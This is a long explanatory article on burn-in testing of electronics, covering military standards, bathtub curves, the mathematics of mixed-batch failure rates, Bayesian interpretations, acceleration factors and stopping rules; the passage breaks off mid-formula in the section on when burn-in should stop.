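# Burn-in testing: what running a system before fielding shows about its reliability

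## What is burn-in testing?

Burn-in testing means running newly made products for hours or days before they enter service, usually under heat, raised voltage or vibration, so that weak units fail in the factory. Electronics manufacturers adopted it around 1960 for missile and spacecraft parts. Engineers have seen in many kinds of hardware that units in a new batch fail quickly at first and then more slowly. This happens because a minority have manufacturing flaws that make them fail after a little use, and burn-in is meant to catch those units.

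Engineers still quote the definition of burn-in from the US Department of Defense's *Test Methods and Procedures for Microelectronics* (1968), better known as MIL-STD-883. It describes burn-in as a screen, a test that the manufacturer applies to every unit to remove the bad ones. Testing only a tenth of a batch would leave the buyers of the other units unprotected. The bad units are "marginal devices", which are parts with an inherent defect, or one caused by some irregularity in production, that shows only after time under stress.

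"Burn-in" also has a narrower official meaning. Electropedia's *burn-in* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), limits the term to a process that only stabilises a product's parameters. A separate entry, Electropedia's *screening test* (2015), covers removing items prone to early failure. Industry seems to mostly ignore this distinction. BSI, the British standards body, gives "burn-in" as the popular name for a short hot run that screens out early failures. The handbook *Environmental Stress Screening* says people in the electronics industry sometimes use "burn-in", "aging" and "screening" interchangeably.

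### An imaginary case: a telephone switch

Suppose a manufacturer builds telephone switches, the large computers that connect calls in an exchange, and burns in each one before delivery. This example uses invented figures to show how a burn-in works.

The engineers first run the switch for 12 hours at room temperature (25 °C) while it handles simulated calls. An idle switch uses few of its circuits, and a flaw in a circuit that carries no traffic can stay hidden. The Department of Defense had the same concern with microcircuits, and its burn-in procedure is meant to exercise every element of the device at its maximum rating or under conditions that reveal flaws equally well.

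The engineers then keep the switch at 50 °C for up to 48 more hours. Heat speeds up many of the processes that turn a flaw into a failure, such as corrosion or the slow movement of atoms through metal, by an amount that depends on the flaw. An hour at 50 °C can therefore reveal more flaws than an hour at 25 °C.

The whole procedure takes at most 60 hours. A circuit board that fails during that time does so in the plant, where technicians are at hand, rather than a month later in a working exchange with subscribers on the line. A switch that passes is ready for service.

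The manufacturer learns something from this test about the workmanship of each switch, but very little about when the switch will wear out, because 60 hours is a tiny fraction of the years an exchange has to run. The test also includes only the calls that the engineers thought to simulate.

### Why burn-in is not a life test

In burn-in testing, a manufacturer runs units of a product until the weak ones fail, then stops the test and ships the rest. People sometimes describe burn-in as running a product until it breaks, but doing that to every unit would leave none to sell.

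Burn-in is easily mistaken for a life test, in which engineers run a sample for long enough, often until units fail, to measure how long a product lasts or how often it fails. The two tests look alike in the oven. MIL-STD-883 lists the same five electrical set-ups for both, and its burn-in procedure uses the life test's circuit diagrams.

Burn-in and the life test differ in how many units are tested, for how long, and where the units go afterwards. Burn-in covers the whole production lot, by default for at least 168 hours. The life test runs a sample for at least 1,000 hours. To get a representative failure rate, the Department of Defense advised continuing the life test until at least one unit had failed, and preferably three or four. It also wanted the test to run past the early failures, which burn-in is meant to catch. If the sample had already gone through an unusual burn-in, the Department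 suggested doubling the minimum to 2,000 hours.

Many units may still be running when a life test ends, but they generally can't be sold. Under the Department's general rule, devices that survive the standard's tests may not ship unless the test was a screen or acceptance test applied to 100 percent of the lot, or the purchase contract allows it. The buyer of a burned-in chip therefore gets a chip that went through the test, while the buyer of a life-tested product gets a different chip of the same type and has to assume it will perform like the ones tested.

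### Qualification, stress screening and tests on prototypes

Qualification, the decision that a type of product made in a given way is good enough to use, also relies on resemblance, because engineers usually base it on samples. BSI describes a long run at high temperature as primarily a tool for qualifying devices and monitoring their reliability; burn-in is a shorter version of the same run. A type can qualify easily and still include an occasional bad unit, so manufacturers of critical equipment use both qualification and burn-in. An Air Force supplement of 20 May 1968 gave MIL-STD-883 separate procedures for screening and for qualifying lots, and a later Department of Defense edition, *MIL-STD-883E*, keeps them separate.

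Environmental stress screening is closer to burn-in. Both cover every unit, but according to the handbook *Burn-In Testing*, stress screening exposes assembled equipment to repeated temperature swings and random vibration, while burn-in in the strict sense holds a product at one temperature for a long time. *How do I test for reliability of my electronics products?*, a guide by the British engineering research organisation TWI, gives typical figures of 168 hours at 125 °C for burn-in and 20 cycles between −10 and +70 °C for stress screening.

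The choice between steady heat and temperature cycling affects which flaws appear. Materials expand by different amounts as they warm, so each cycle stresses the joints between them. An article in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling therefore recommends steady temperature for finding defective components and temperature cycling for finding defective connections and packaging. A weak solder joint could survive a week in a hot oven and then crack on the tenth cold start. The boundary between the two methods is partly a matter of convention, though. Quanterion's *Environmental Stress Screening*, a guide from a reliability consultancy, treats burn-in as the mildest kind of stress screening.

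A highly accelerated life test finds weak points in a design while it is still cheap to change. Engineers take a few prototypes and raise the heat, cold and vibration far beyond anything expected in use until something fails. Then they find the cause, repair the prototype if they can, and push further. Electronics Cooling describes a similar procedure on as few as three to five models, in which a product that has to work at 50 °C should keep working at 60 °C or more. If it doesn't, the engineers repair it and continue. The test gives them a list of weaknesses and an idea of the margin. Despite its name, it does not measure how long a product will last or the chance that a customer's unit will fail in its first year.

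Reliability growth is the gradual improvement of a product through rounds of testing, fixing and retesting. Burn-in can also involve repairs. NASA's guidance for builders of small satellites describes running the flight hardware to bring out workmanship defects, correcting them, and then showing a sufficient period without failures. But re-soldering a bad joint improves only that satellite, while a growth programme aims to improve every satellite built afterwards, for example by redesigning the joint so that it is hard to solder badly.

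The second remedy is better where it is available. The IEC's *Reliability stress screening* (2006), an international standard for repairable assemblies, accordingly covers only assemblies whose reliability in the early period is unacceptably low and to which other methods, such as reliability growth programmes and quality control, do not apply.

### Reliability, failure rate and the bathtub curve

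All of these tests are meant to support some claim about reliability, which in engineering means the probability that an item will perform its intended function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Adams points out in *What is reliability?*, a NASA primer, that a statement of reliability is complete only when it gives the probability, the function, the time and the conditions. "This pump is 95 percent reliable" is therefore incomplete. A complete statement would be "This pump has a 95 percent chance of delivering ten litres a minute for 1,000 hours in clean water below 30 °C." A buyer who plans to pump seawater can see from the stated conditions that the claim doesn't cover that use.

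The conditions are the part of a reliability claim that people most easily leave out. In Electropedia's entry for *reliability*, they include how the item operates, the stress on it, its surroundings and its maintenance. The operating envelope is the range of conditions that a reliability claim covers. In the opening paragraphs of MIL-STD-883, the Department of Defense acknowledged in 1968 that a laboratory could reproduce it only in part. It wrote that the only true test for a particular application and place is "an actual service test under the same conditions". MIL-STD-883E repeats the sentence.

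A second quantity, the failure rate, describes how risk changes with age. It is the chance of failing in the next short interval, per unit of time, for a unit that has survived so far. In NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook, the US standards agency compares it to a speedometer, which gives the speed at this instant and may show something else a moment later. In symbols,

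h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)),

where F(t) is the share of units that have failed by time t and f(t) is the speed at which that share is growing. Dividing by 1 − F(t), the share still alive, is what removes the dead units from the reckoning. Suppose 1,000 units reach the start of their thirteenth month and 5 of them fail during it. A month is about 720 hours, so the estimated rate for that month is 5 / (1,000 × 720), or roughly 7 failures per million hours of operation. It makes no difference how many units died in the first year.

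When engineers plot failure rate against age, they often get a curve shaped like a bathtub in cross-section, though how many products follow it is disputed. The rate starts high and drops fast during the period of early failure, or infant mortality, which NIST says usually lasts several weeks to a few months. A power supply that fails in its second week because of a badly soldered joint is an example. The rate then stays roughly level for a long time, and failures in this period owe little to age, as when a voltage surge destroys a healthy router. Finally, the rate climbs as parts wear out. For example, the bearings of cooling fans run dry, and fans of the same age begin to fail one after another.

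Burn-in is meant to get a product through its early-failure period before it leaves the factory. It does not delay wear-out, and if the manufacturer applies too much stress or runs the test for too long, it uses up some of the product's useful life.

The first stretch is steep mostly because of latent defects, which are flaws that pass inspection and cause a failure only after time or stress. MIL-STD-883 gives a good example in its procedure for testing seals. A microcircuit package with a minute leak works perfectly when it leaves the line, but unlike a package with a sound seal, it slowly lets in moist air, which degrades the circuit until it fails.

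A design fault is a flaw in the design or the code, so every copy has it. If the designer puts a heat-sensitive capacitor next to the hottest component on the board, every board has that flaw. Burn-in may well expose it, which is useful, but throwing out the boards that failed does not help, because the ones that passed have the same layout and are only somewhat further from failing.

### From missiles to software

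Screening of integrated circuits began with the Minuteman missile programme in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Missile builders cared about single parts because, if a system needs all its components and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. A guidance computer with 1,000 parts, each 99.9 percent likely to last the mission, has about a 37 percent chance of lasting it. According to the VIP Club, an association of retired employees of the computer maker Univac and its successors, even space-rated parts were not good enough for Univac's work on Minuteman. Its engineers gave each part a serial number, put it through an electrical and environmental screen and a powered burn-in, and recorded how far its measurements had shifted. According to an abstract in the archive of the NASA Office of Logic Design, engineers for the Apollo Guidance Computer burned in each lot of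 circuits, examined what had failed and how, and used the results to accept or reject the whole lot. The Department of Defense and NASA developed the first MIL-STD-883 together, and it appeared on 1 May 1968.

In the 1970s the US military made its suppliers apply environmental stress screening to all of their production, which was expensive. In the 1980s, according to Electronics Cooling, large electronics companies began looking for the cause of each failure in stress tests, so that they could correct the process and then test only samples, or stop testing. AT&T, Boeing, Hewlett Packard and IBM were among the firms that adopted this approach. Software engineers borrowed the word "burn-in" for long continuous runs of a program before release, which they also call soak tests, and the term has since spread to trial periods for autonomous systems. It fits software awkwardly because burn-in was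 valued for separating good copies of a product from bad ones, and every copy of a program is the same.

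## Why do units that survive burn-in fail less often?

Units that survive burn-in fail less often mainly because many of the weak units in their batch failed during the test. The test usually does nothing to strengthen the units that pass. *Statistical Estimation Procedures for the "Burn-In" Process* (Barlow, Proschan and Scheuer, 1966), a RAND Corporation memorandum for NASA, suggested this explanation.

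### How a mixed batch gets a falling failure rate

Suppose that a share p of new units is weak and the rest are strong. Each weak unit has a constant failure rate a, and each strong unit has a much lower constant rate b. A unit with a constant rate a has a chance e^(−at) of lasting to age t, and its mean life is 1/a. The share of the whole batch still alive at age t is therefore

S(t) = p·e^(−at) + (1 − p)·e^(−bt),

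and the speed at which units are failing is

f(t) = p·a·e^(−at) + (1 − p)·b·e^(−bt).

Dividing f(t) by S(t) gives the failure rate:

h(t) = w(t)·a + (1 − w(t))·b, with w(t) = p·e^(−at) / S(t).

Here w(t) is the share of weak units among the survivors, so the batch's failure rate is an average of a and b, weighted by the mix of units left. Weak units fail faster, so w(t) shrinks as the batch ages and the average falls towards b, even though a and b themselves stay constant.

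The slope of the curve is

h′(t) = −w(t)·(1 − w(t))·(a − b)²,

which is minus the variance of the failure rates among the survivors. The more the units differ, the faster the batch's rate falls, and if they are all alike it doesn't fall at all. Suhir (2019), in *To Burn-In, or Not to Burn-In*, found the same relation at the start of life for products built from mass-produced components whose failure rates follow a bell curve. He proposed the initial slope as a criterion for whether to burn in, since a slope near zero means that there are no early failures to remove.

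The criterion is hard to apply to a mature product. As Suhir points out, so few units fail early that a manufacturer may have to destroy many devices to find out whether the failure rate is falling.

### A worked example

Suppose 2 percent of new units are weak, with a mean life of 100 hours, and 98 percent are strong, with a mean life of 1,000,000 hours. (The second figure means a rate of one failure per million hours. Real units would wear out long before that.) A batch of 10,000 then has 200 weak units.

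The manufacturer burns in the batch for 168 hours at normal stress. About 163 of the weak units fail, along with one or two strong ones. About 37 weak units remain among roughly 9,836 survivors, or 0.38 percent.

In a year of continuous use (8,760 hours), practically every weak unit fails, and so do about 0.87 percent of the strong ones. The chance that a delivered unit fails in its first year therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the delivered units are weak.

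| Hours of burn-in | Weak units among survivors | Failures per million hours at delivery | Chance of failing in first year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 201 | 2.9% |
| 48 | 1.2% | 126 | 2.1% |
| 168 | 0.38% | 39 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.014% | 2.4 | 0.89% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 1.0 | 0.87% |

The first week of burn-in cuts the first-year failure rate by more than half. The next two weeks lower it by about another third of a percentage point, and further testing gains almost nothing. Burn-in can't lower the rate below 0.87 percent, because that is the strong units' chance of failing. After about 530 hours, the test destroys strong units faster than weak ones. Whether a manufacturer should stop well before then depends on the cost of an hour of testing and the cost of a failure in the field.

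HBK, a company that sells reliability software, lists the survivors' mean remaining life among the common measures of a burn-in, but this measure can hide the benefit. In this example, 168 hours of burn-in raises it by less than 2 percent, from about 980,000 to 996,000 hours, because the strong units dominate the average. A buyer who cares about the first year would learn little from it.

### When burn-in does nothing, or does harm

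Now remove the weak units from the example, so that every unit has the same constant rate b. The chance that a unit lasts another t hours, given that it has already lasted s hours, is

e^(−b(s + t)) / e^(−bs) = e^(−bt).

Burn-in doesn't improve units with a constant failure rate, because their chance of surviving a further period doesn't depend on how long they have already run. If each unit has a 0.87 percent chance of failing in a year, a manufacturer who burns in 10,000 of them for 168 hours loses one or two and ships the rest with the same 0.87 percent chance of failing in the first year.

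If the failure rate rises with age, burn-in makes the delivered units worse. A common way to model this is the Weibull distribution, whose failure rate is

h(t) = (β/η)·(t/η)^(β−1).

The scale η is measured in hours, and the shape β determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate falls if β is below 1, stays level if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1. NIST gives the example of car fuel pumps with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30 percent of these pumps fail within five years. If the maker first ran every pump for 168 hours, about 31 percent of the survivors would fail in their first five years with the customer. If the maker ran them for 800 hours, about 35 percent would. The percentage rises because burn-in uses up part of each pump's life and there is no group of bad pumps to remove.

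Suhir warns that, besides destroying weak units, raised stress may permanently damage healthy ones, and that nobody can say how often this happens. Highly accelerated life testing, which he describes as the usual way to carry out burn-in, gives no information about such damage.

HBK therefore advises engineers to collect failure times from earlier tests or from the field and plot them before deciding on a burn-in. A Weibull plot with a slope below 1 indicates a falling failure rate, and a histogram with two humps indicates two groups of units.

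Real groups are rarely as clear-cut as those in the worked example. In one of HBK's examples, 36.6 percent of the units are weak, and the goal is a 99 percent chance of surviving a 50-hour mission after burn-in. Units that survive 50 hours of burn-in have a 96.3 percent chance, and those that survive 100 hours have a 97.3 percent chance. Reaching 99 percent takes about 650 hours. Extending burn-in from 950 to 1,000 hours raises the chance only from 99.17 to 99.18 percent.

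HBK's figures also imply that about a quarter of the units fail during those 650 hours, yet roughly 16 percent of the survivors still come from the weak group. Each weak survivor has a nearly 5 percent chance of failing in the next 50 hours, against about 0.3 percent for a strong unit. The batch as a whole meets its 99 percent goal, but a buyer who gets a weak survivor has a unit that is much less reliable than average.

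### Falling failure rates in real data

Barlow and colleagues thought there was ample evidence that failure rates fall with age in certain classes of equipment. They cited data on airline electronic and electromechanical subassemblies, a survey of semiconductors, and a finding that the lifetimes of integrated circuits roughly followed a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.5. With that shape, the failure rate halves each time the age of the circuits quadruples. Some engineers of the period instead read the semiconductor data as showing a failure rate that rose before it fell.

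The method that Barlow and colleagues described for estimating such a curve can't settle that kind of disagreement, because it assumes that the failure rate falls. They illustrated it with ten invented items, six of which fail, the first three at 4, 9 and 11 hours. Dividing each failure by the hours that all the running items accumulated since the previous one gives estimates of 1/40, 1/45 and 1/16 per hour. Because the third estimate is almost three times the second, the method combines the three intervals into one estimate of about 0.03 per hour for the first 11 hours, after which the curve steps down as assumed. This is a sensible way to use a small amount of data if an engineer already has good reason to expect the rate to fall, but the resulting curve isn't evidence that it does.

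Even when data show a falling failure rate, the fall may not describe any single machine. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000; first published in 1963) examined the times between successive air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled times seemed to show a falling failure rate, but each airplane's failures, analysed separately, fitted a constant rate that differed from one airplane to another. Most of the long gaps between failures came from the better airplanes. The worse airplanes therefore made up a smaller share of the longer gaps, so the pooled rate could fall without any air conditioner improving.

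The pooled failure rate can fall even while every unit gets worse. *Understanding the shape of the mixture failure rate* (Finkelstein, 2009) notes that mixing groups with falling rates always gives a falling rate, but mixing groups with rising rates can also give one, at least for a time. Suppose the weak units in the worked example age, so that their failure rate climbs each hour by 0.1 percent of its starting value. After 168 hours, each surviving weak unit is 17 percent more likely to fail in the next hour than when it was new. Yet the batch's rate has dropped from 201 to about 39 failures per million hours, because so many weak units have already failed. *On mixture failure rate ordering* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2005) attributes the effect to the weakest populations failing first, which bends the mixture's failure rate curve downwards.

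Suhir describes the flat middle of the bathtub curve as a balance between two processes, in which the loss of bad units lowers the failure rate while physical degradation raises it. On his account, a batch can have a level failure rate even though its units are ageing all the time. The textbook account instead treats the flat middle as a period when age hardly matters.

### Does burn-in remove weak units, or just find out about them?

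In 1997 Henry Block and Thomas Savits published *Burn-In*, a survey of the mathematics of the subject, in *Statistical Science*. They treated burn-in in the usual way, as a means of eliminating early failures. In a comment in the same issue, *"Burn-In" Makes Us Feel Good*, Nicholas Lynn and Nozer Singpurwalla argued that burn-in is chiefly a way of learning about an item, and that the bathtub curve often reflects an engineer's uncertainty rather than anything that happens inside the item.

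Their argument depends on separating two failure rates. The model failure rate, h(t | θ), is the rate an item would have at age t if the engineer knew its quality, which the symbol θ stands for. In the worked example θ has two possible values, weak and strong, and the model rate is constant for each. The predictive failure rate is the one an engineer should use when θ is unknown. It averages the model rates over what the engineer believes about the item, given that it has lasted this long:

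h(t) = ∫ h(t | θ)·π(θ | T > t) dθ.

T is the time when the item fails, and π(θ | T > t) is the engineer's belief about its quality θ after seeing it survive to age t. To find this belief using Bayes' rule, the engineer multiplies the starting belief in each value of θ by the chance that an item of that quality would have survived to age t, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

With two possible qualities, the integral reduces to the earlier formula for a mixed batch, except that w(t) is now the engineer's degree of belief that this particular item is weak, rather than the share of weak units among the survivors. The predictive rate falls as the engineer becomes more confident that the item is not weak. If wear then makes the model rate climb fast enough, the predictive rate rises again, producing a bathtub curve even though the item itself never improved.

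Lynn and Singpurwalla allowed an exception for items that harden with use. Some metals, for example, become stronger as repeated loading deforms them slightly. The model failure rate of such a part does fall at first, and running it before delivery improves the part itself.

NIST, on the other hand, presents the bathtub curve as a pattern that people have repeatedly found by counting failures in many kinds of components and systems. The two positions are largely compatible. A curve that engineers plot from thousands of returned units describes how those units failed as a group, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But Proschan's airplanes show that it can be very wrong to read the curve as the history of a single unit.

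Whether burn-in is "chiefly" learning is harder to settle. In the batch of 10,000, burn-in physically changes what the manufacturer ships, because the 163 weak units that fail in the factory never reach customers, who therefore see fewer failures. In defence of Lynn and Singpurwalla, the heat is useful only because the manufacturer doesn't know which units are weak. A manufacturer who could tell by looking would throw those units out without using the oven. For mass production, it seems fairest to say that burn-in finds and removes the weak units in a single step, and that most of the customer's benefit comes from the removal.

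### One item of unknown quality

The two views differ when there is only one item. Suppose an engineer has a single computer for a spacecraft and believes there is a 2 percent chance that it is weak, in the sense of the worked example. The computer runs for 168 hours without failing. By the same arithmetic as before, the engineer should lower the estimated chance that it is weak to 0.38 percent, and the estimated chance that it fails in the first year from 2.9 to 1.2 percent.

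This time the population was a single computer, which survived, so the test removed nothing from it. The test also did not change the computer's chance of failing within a year, which is still 0.87 percent if it is strong and almost certain if it is weak. Only the engineer's confidence in the computer has increased, so Lynn and Singpurwalla's account is clearly right here. The test can still be well worth running, since a failure on the ground would have let the engineer replace the computer before launch.

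Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, showed that if an item has a constant but unknown failure rate, the failure rate the engineer predicts falls the longer the item survives. This holds whatever the engineer believed at the start, unless they were already certain of the rate, in which case the prediction stays level. Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993), in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, gave a simpler version that counts separate trials instead of continuous time.

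A valve that may stick each time it opens is an example of the version with trials. Suppose the chance of sticking is the same at every opening, and the engineer initially thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n openings without trouble, the predictive chance that the valve sticks next time is 1/(n + 2). This chance starts at one half, falls to one third after one success, and reaches 1 percent after 98, even though the valve itself has not changed.

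The result also depends on the engineer's initial estimate. A colleague who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the spacecraft computer was weak would lower that estimate to about 4.5 percent after the same 168 hours, and would put the chance of failure in the first year at about 5.3 percent instead of 1.2 percent. If the factory had good records of earlier batches, they could look up how many units usually turn out to be weak. For a new kind of computer there may be no such records, and then they can't determine from the test alone whose initial estimate is right.

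### Learning about a design

So far we have assumed that each unit is weak or strong independently of the others. Suppose instead that the uncertainty is about the design, which all the units share. There is a 2 percent chance that a design mistake gives every unit a mean life of 100 hours, and a 98 percent chance that every unit has a mean life of a million hours.

Running one unit for 168 hours without a failure lowers the chance of a bad design to 0.38 percent, as before, but the result now applies to every other unit too. If ten units all survive 168 hours, the chance falls to about one in a billion, and the manufacturer has no reason to burn in the other 9,990. When manufacturing defects are independent, ten good units provide almost no evidence about whether the eleventh has a bad solder joint, so the manufacturer has to test every one.

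As with any design fault, discarding the units that fail would not help, because each survivor would still have a mean remaining life of 100 hours.

Many real burn-ins, including those for the Apollo Guidance Computer, remove weak units and also test the lot as a whole. If far more circuits fail than usual, the lot probably has a problem that the survivors share, such as a contaminated chemical bath, so they deserve less trust than the survivors of an ordinary lot. The calculation with a fixed 2 percent of weak units leaves this out because it treats the quality of the lot as already known.

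## How are the stress and the duration chosen?

Engineers choose the stress so that a few hours of testing are equivalent to weeks or months of ordinary use. They choose the duration by comparing the factory cost of another hour of testing with what it would save in the field.

The engineer Andrew Rawicz briefly ran 120 V billboard lamps at 240 V, which made their filaments much hotter than they would ever get on a billboard. A thin spot in a filament gets hotter than the rest of the wire, so lamps with this flaw tend to burn out first. The test has to be brief because a sound filament won't last long at 240 V either.

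### How much use does an hour of heat stand for?

The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal use that one hour under raised stress stands for. For heat, engineers usually calculate it with a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

A = exp[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

A is the acceleration factor. T_use and T_test are the temperatures in use and in the oven, in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy barrier that atoms must overcome for the damage to advance. When E is higher, the same rise in temperature speeds up the damage more.

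Suppose a chip runs at 55 °C in use and at 125 °C in the oven, or 328.15 and 398.15 kelvins. The difference between 1/T_use and 1/T_test is 0.000536, and dividing it by k gives 6.22. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the factor is e^(0.7 × 6.22), or about 78. A burn-in of 168 hours is then equivalent to about 13,000 hours, or 18 months, of use. If the activation energy is 0.3 eV, the same burn-in is equivalent to only about six weeks of use.

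| Activation energy | Acceleration factor, 125 °C against 55 °C | Normal use that 168 hours stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 6 weeks |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 5 months |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 18 months |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | nearly 10 years |

Each failure process has its own activation energy, so one batch can have several acceleration factors. An engineer who claims that a week of burn-in covers the first 18 months of use assumes that the important flaws have an activation energy of about 0.7 eV. The formula doesn't apply to some flaws. A package with a leaky seal, for example, fails because moisture gets in, and a dry oven may never reveal the leak, however hot it is. The calculation works only if heat speeds up the same physical process that causes failures in use, and learned systems such as neural networks have no comparable law.

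To measure an activation energy, engineers can test two groups of the same device at different temperatures and compare how fast they fail. In Suhir's example, 1.5 percent of the first group fail in 12 hours at 125 °C, and 3.5 percent of the second fail in 24 hours at 150 °C. He calculates an activation energy of 0.81 eV, but he uses a survival rate of 88.5 percent for the second group instead of 96.5 percent. With the correct rate, the same method gives about 0.10 eV.

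This slip greatly changes how much operating time the burn-in represents, since 168 hours at 125 °C are equivalent to about three years at 55 °C if the activation energy is 0.81 eV, but less than two weeks if it is 0.10 eV. The example also uses a constant failure rate, although in a mixed batch the average rate over 24 hours is lower than over 12. Comparing how long each group takes to lose the same share of its units would be safer.

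Raised voltage speeds up other kinds of damage, such as the breakdown of the thin insulating layers inside a chip. A common formula for it is

A_V = exp[γ · (V_test − V_use)],

where γ measures how sensitive the flaw is to voltage. If γ is 10 per volt, running a 1.0 V chip at 1.3 V gives a factor of about 20. Engineers often multiply this by the factor for heat, which assumes that the two stresses don't affect each other. Suhir warns that the effects of different stresses do not simply add up in reliability engineering, so a combination of stresses has to be chosen as a combination.

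### The military procedure for microcircuits

The best-known burn-in schedule is 160 hours at 125 °C, from Method 1015 of MIL-STD-883. In the MIL-STD-883E version of the method, the US Department of Defense's *Burn-In Test*, manufacturers stress devices at or above their maximum rated conditions. They can shorten the test by raising the temperature, using a table of equivalent times and temperatures.

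Any such table is based on an assumed activation energy. If a manufacturer raises the oven from 125 to 150 °C, the equivalent of 160 hours at 125 °C is about 48 hours for a flaw with an activation energy of 0.7 eV but about 95 hours for one with 0.3 eV, so the table's entry for 150 °C can't be right for both.

In a static burn-in, the manufacturer holds steady voltages on the chip's pins. In a dynamic burn-in, changing signals make the circuits switch as they would in use. *Burn In*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, describes dynamic burn-in as generally more effective because the switching heats the chip from inside and exercises defects sensitive to electric fields. However, the IEEE uses "static" to mean heating devices without power, which the Department of Defense lists separately as a stabilization bake.

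How much burn-in a chip goes through depends on its class. *MIL-M-38510/652B*, a US Department of Defense specification for one group of microcircuits, requires two static burn-ins and a dynamic one for class S devices, the grade for spacecraft. Class B devices, the ordinary military grade, need only the second static burn-in. Between stages, the manufacturer measures the chips again and checks that no reading has changed by more than its "delta limit". A chip that still works after burn-in can therefore be rejected because its readings have drifted too far.

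In September 2019, the US Department of Defense split MIL-STD-883 into parts and put burn-in, now Method 1015.12, in the part on environmental tests. The current edition of that part is *Environmental Test Methods for Microcircuits Part 1* (2024), also called MIL-STD-883-1 with Change 2, dated 19 April. A one-page notice followed on 3 July.

A separate specification, MIL-PRF-38535, contains the general requirements for military microcircuits, including screening. In January 2026 the version in the official database was still revision M, DLA Land and Maritime's *Integrated Circuits (Microcircuits) Manufacturing, General Specification for* (2022). The specification defines the "percent defective allowable", the largest share of a lot that can fail a screen before the manufacturer has to reject the lot.

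### Shorter burn-ins for commercial chips

According to Suhir, commercial manufacturers burn in for no more than a day or two, if at all. An article on the trade site 3D InCites describes even shorter tests at Amkor, a company that packages and tests chips. Amkor typically sets the voltage about 30 percent above normal and the temperature between 95 and 105 °C. The burn-in then takes from a couple of seconds to a couple of minutes, or a couple of hours for some chips, depending on their size.

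These times make sense only if the flaws respond very strongly to stress or would fail almost at once anyway. With the voltage factor of 20 from the earlier example and an activation energy of 0.7 eV, burn-in at 100 °C has a combined acceleration factor of about 400, so two minutes would equal 13 hours of use at 55 °C. Covering the first three months of use in two minutes would require a factor of about 65,000.

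Keeping the stress even across thousands of chips is hard because chips heat themselves as they run. A chip with a high leakage current can get hotter, leak more and get hotter still until it destroys itself. Amkor's equipment therefore controls the temperature of individual chips as well as the chamber. Engineers measure the lowest voltage at which each chip works before and after burn-in to see how the stress has affected it.

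Amkor usually burns in chips after cutting them from the silicon wafer and packaging them. A manufacturer can also burn them in earlier, while they are still on the wafer, to avoid spending money on packages for chips that are about to fail. But wafer-level burn-in can't find a bad seal or a broken connection between chip and package, because the chips haven't been packaged yet. Amkor expects wafer-level burn-in to become more important for chips in phones and other handheld devices. For mature manufacturing processes whose early failures are well understood, Amkor suggests limiting burn-in to samples or dropping it.

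### Temperature cycles and vibration

Steady heat is often the wrong stress for flaws in joints and packages, as the comparison of burn-in with stress screening showed. In the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-883K*, a superseded edition, the standard temperature-cycling test for microcircuits takes them from −65 to 150 °C and back at least ten times. They stay at each extreme for at least ten minutes and move between extremes in no more than a minute. The move has to be fast because a slow change lets the materials warm together, which puts less strain on the joints between them.

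A complete radio or radar would not survive such extremes, so assembled equipment is tested more gently. In the *Tri-Service Environmental Stress Screening Guidelines* (1993), the US Departments of the Army, Navy, and Air Force recommend temperature cycling and random vibration, which shakes the equipment at many frequencies at once. The stress can be harsher than anything in service, but it must not exceed what the design can withstand. The aim is to expose defects, and the departments tell managers not to hold factory failures against the contractor.

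The departments advise against writing one fixed stress profile into every request for bids. Two boxes on the same vibrating table can shake very differently inside, so engineers first measure the equipment's response with sensors. They can also raise the vibration in steps to find the margin, or start from a screen that worked on similar equipment. For small orders of less critical items, temperature cycling alone may be enough.

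Engineers also have to choose when to screen. Repairing a finished system in the user's hands costs orders of magnitude more than repairing a single part, which favours screening early, but some flaws appear only after assembly. The chipmaker Microchip's *ATP Screening Test (-H) Hardened* combines several stresses: a minute of random vibration, one temperature cycle between 85 and −55 °C, and 40 hours at 105 °C. By the Arrhenius formula, those 40 hours are equivalent to about six weeks at 55 °C if the activation energy is 0.7 eV, or about one week if it is 0.3 eV.

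### How many defects get through?

A screen can miss a defect in two ways. The stress may fail to turn the flaw into a fault, or the fault may occur without anyone noticing, for example because it comes and goes while nobody is measuring. In *Environmental Stress Screening*, engineers at Hughes Aircraft combined the two into

test strength = screening strength × probability of detection.

Suppose a production run has 100 latent defects, the stress turns 80 percent of them into faults, and the measurements catch 90 percent of those. The test strength is 0.72, so the manufacturer finds 72 defects and ships 28. Of these, 20 are still latent and 8 have already become faults that the measurements missed. Better measurements could catch those 8 without more stress on the equipment.

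Engineers cannot tell from the number of factory failures how many defects remain unless they know the test strength. If 10 units fail, the run may have started with 12 defects or with 50. Hughes therefore proposed estimating the initial number in advance. In data on about 624,000 microelectronic devices, factories had found 160 defective parts per million, and another 343 per million had failed in the field. Together, these suggest about 500 defects per million, or one in a system with 2,000 such chips. The estimate is deliberately high because some of the field failures may not have come from latent defects.

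Hughes admitted that its methods were based on little data and would not suit every product, but they still give a manufacturer something to compare with the actual results. Similarly, according to the military guidelines, a screen that finds no faults in early production may be too weak.

### When should burn-in stop?

Clarotti and Spizzichino proposed a rule for choosing the duration by cost, and Block, Mi and Savits took it up for mixed batches. Let b be the length of the burn-in (in the previous section, b was the failure rate of the strong units). Let τ be the time for which the customer needs the product to work. A unit that fails during burn-in costs the manufacturer c₀, one that fails before the customer's time τ is up costs C, and one that lasts the whole time brings a gain of K. Burn-in should stop when

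f(b + τ) / f(b) = (C − c₀) / (C + K).

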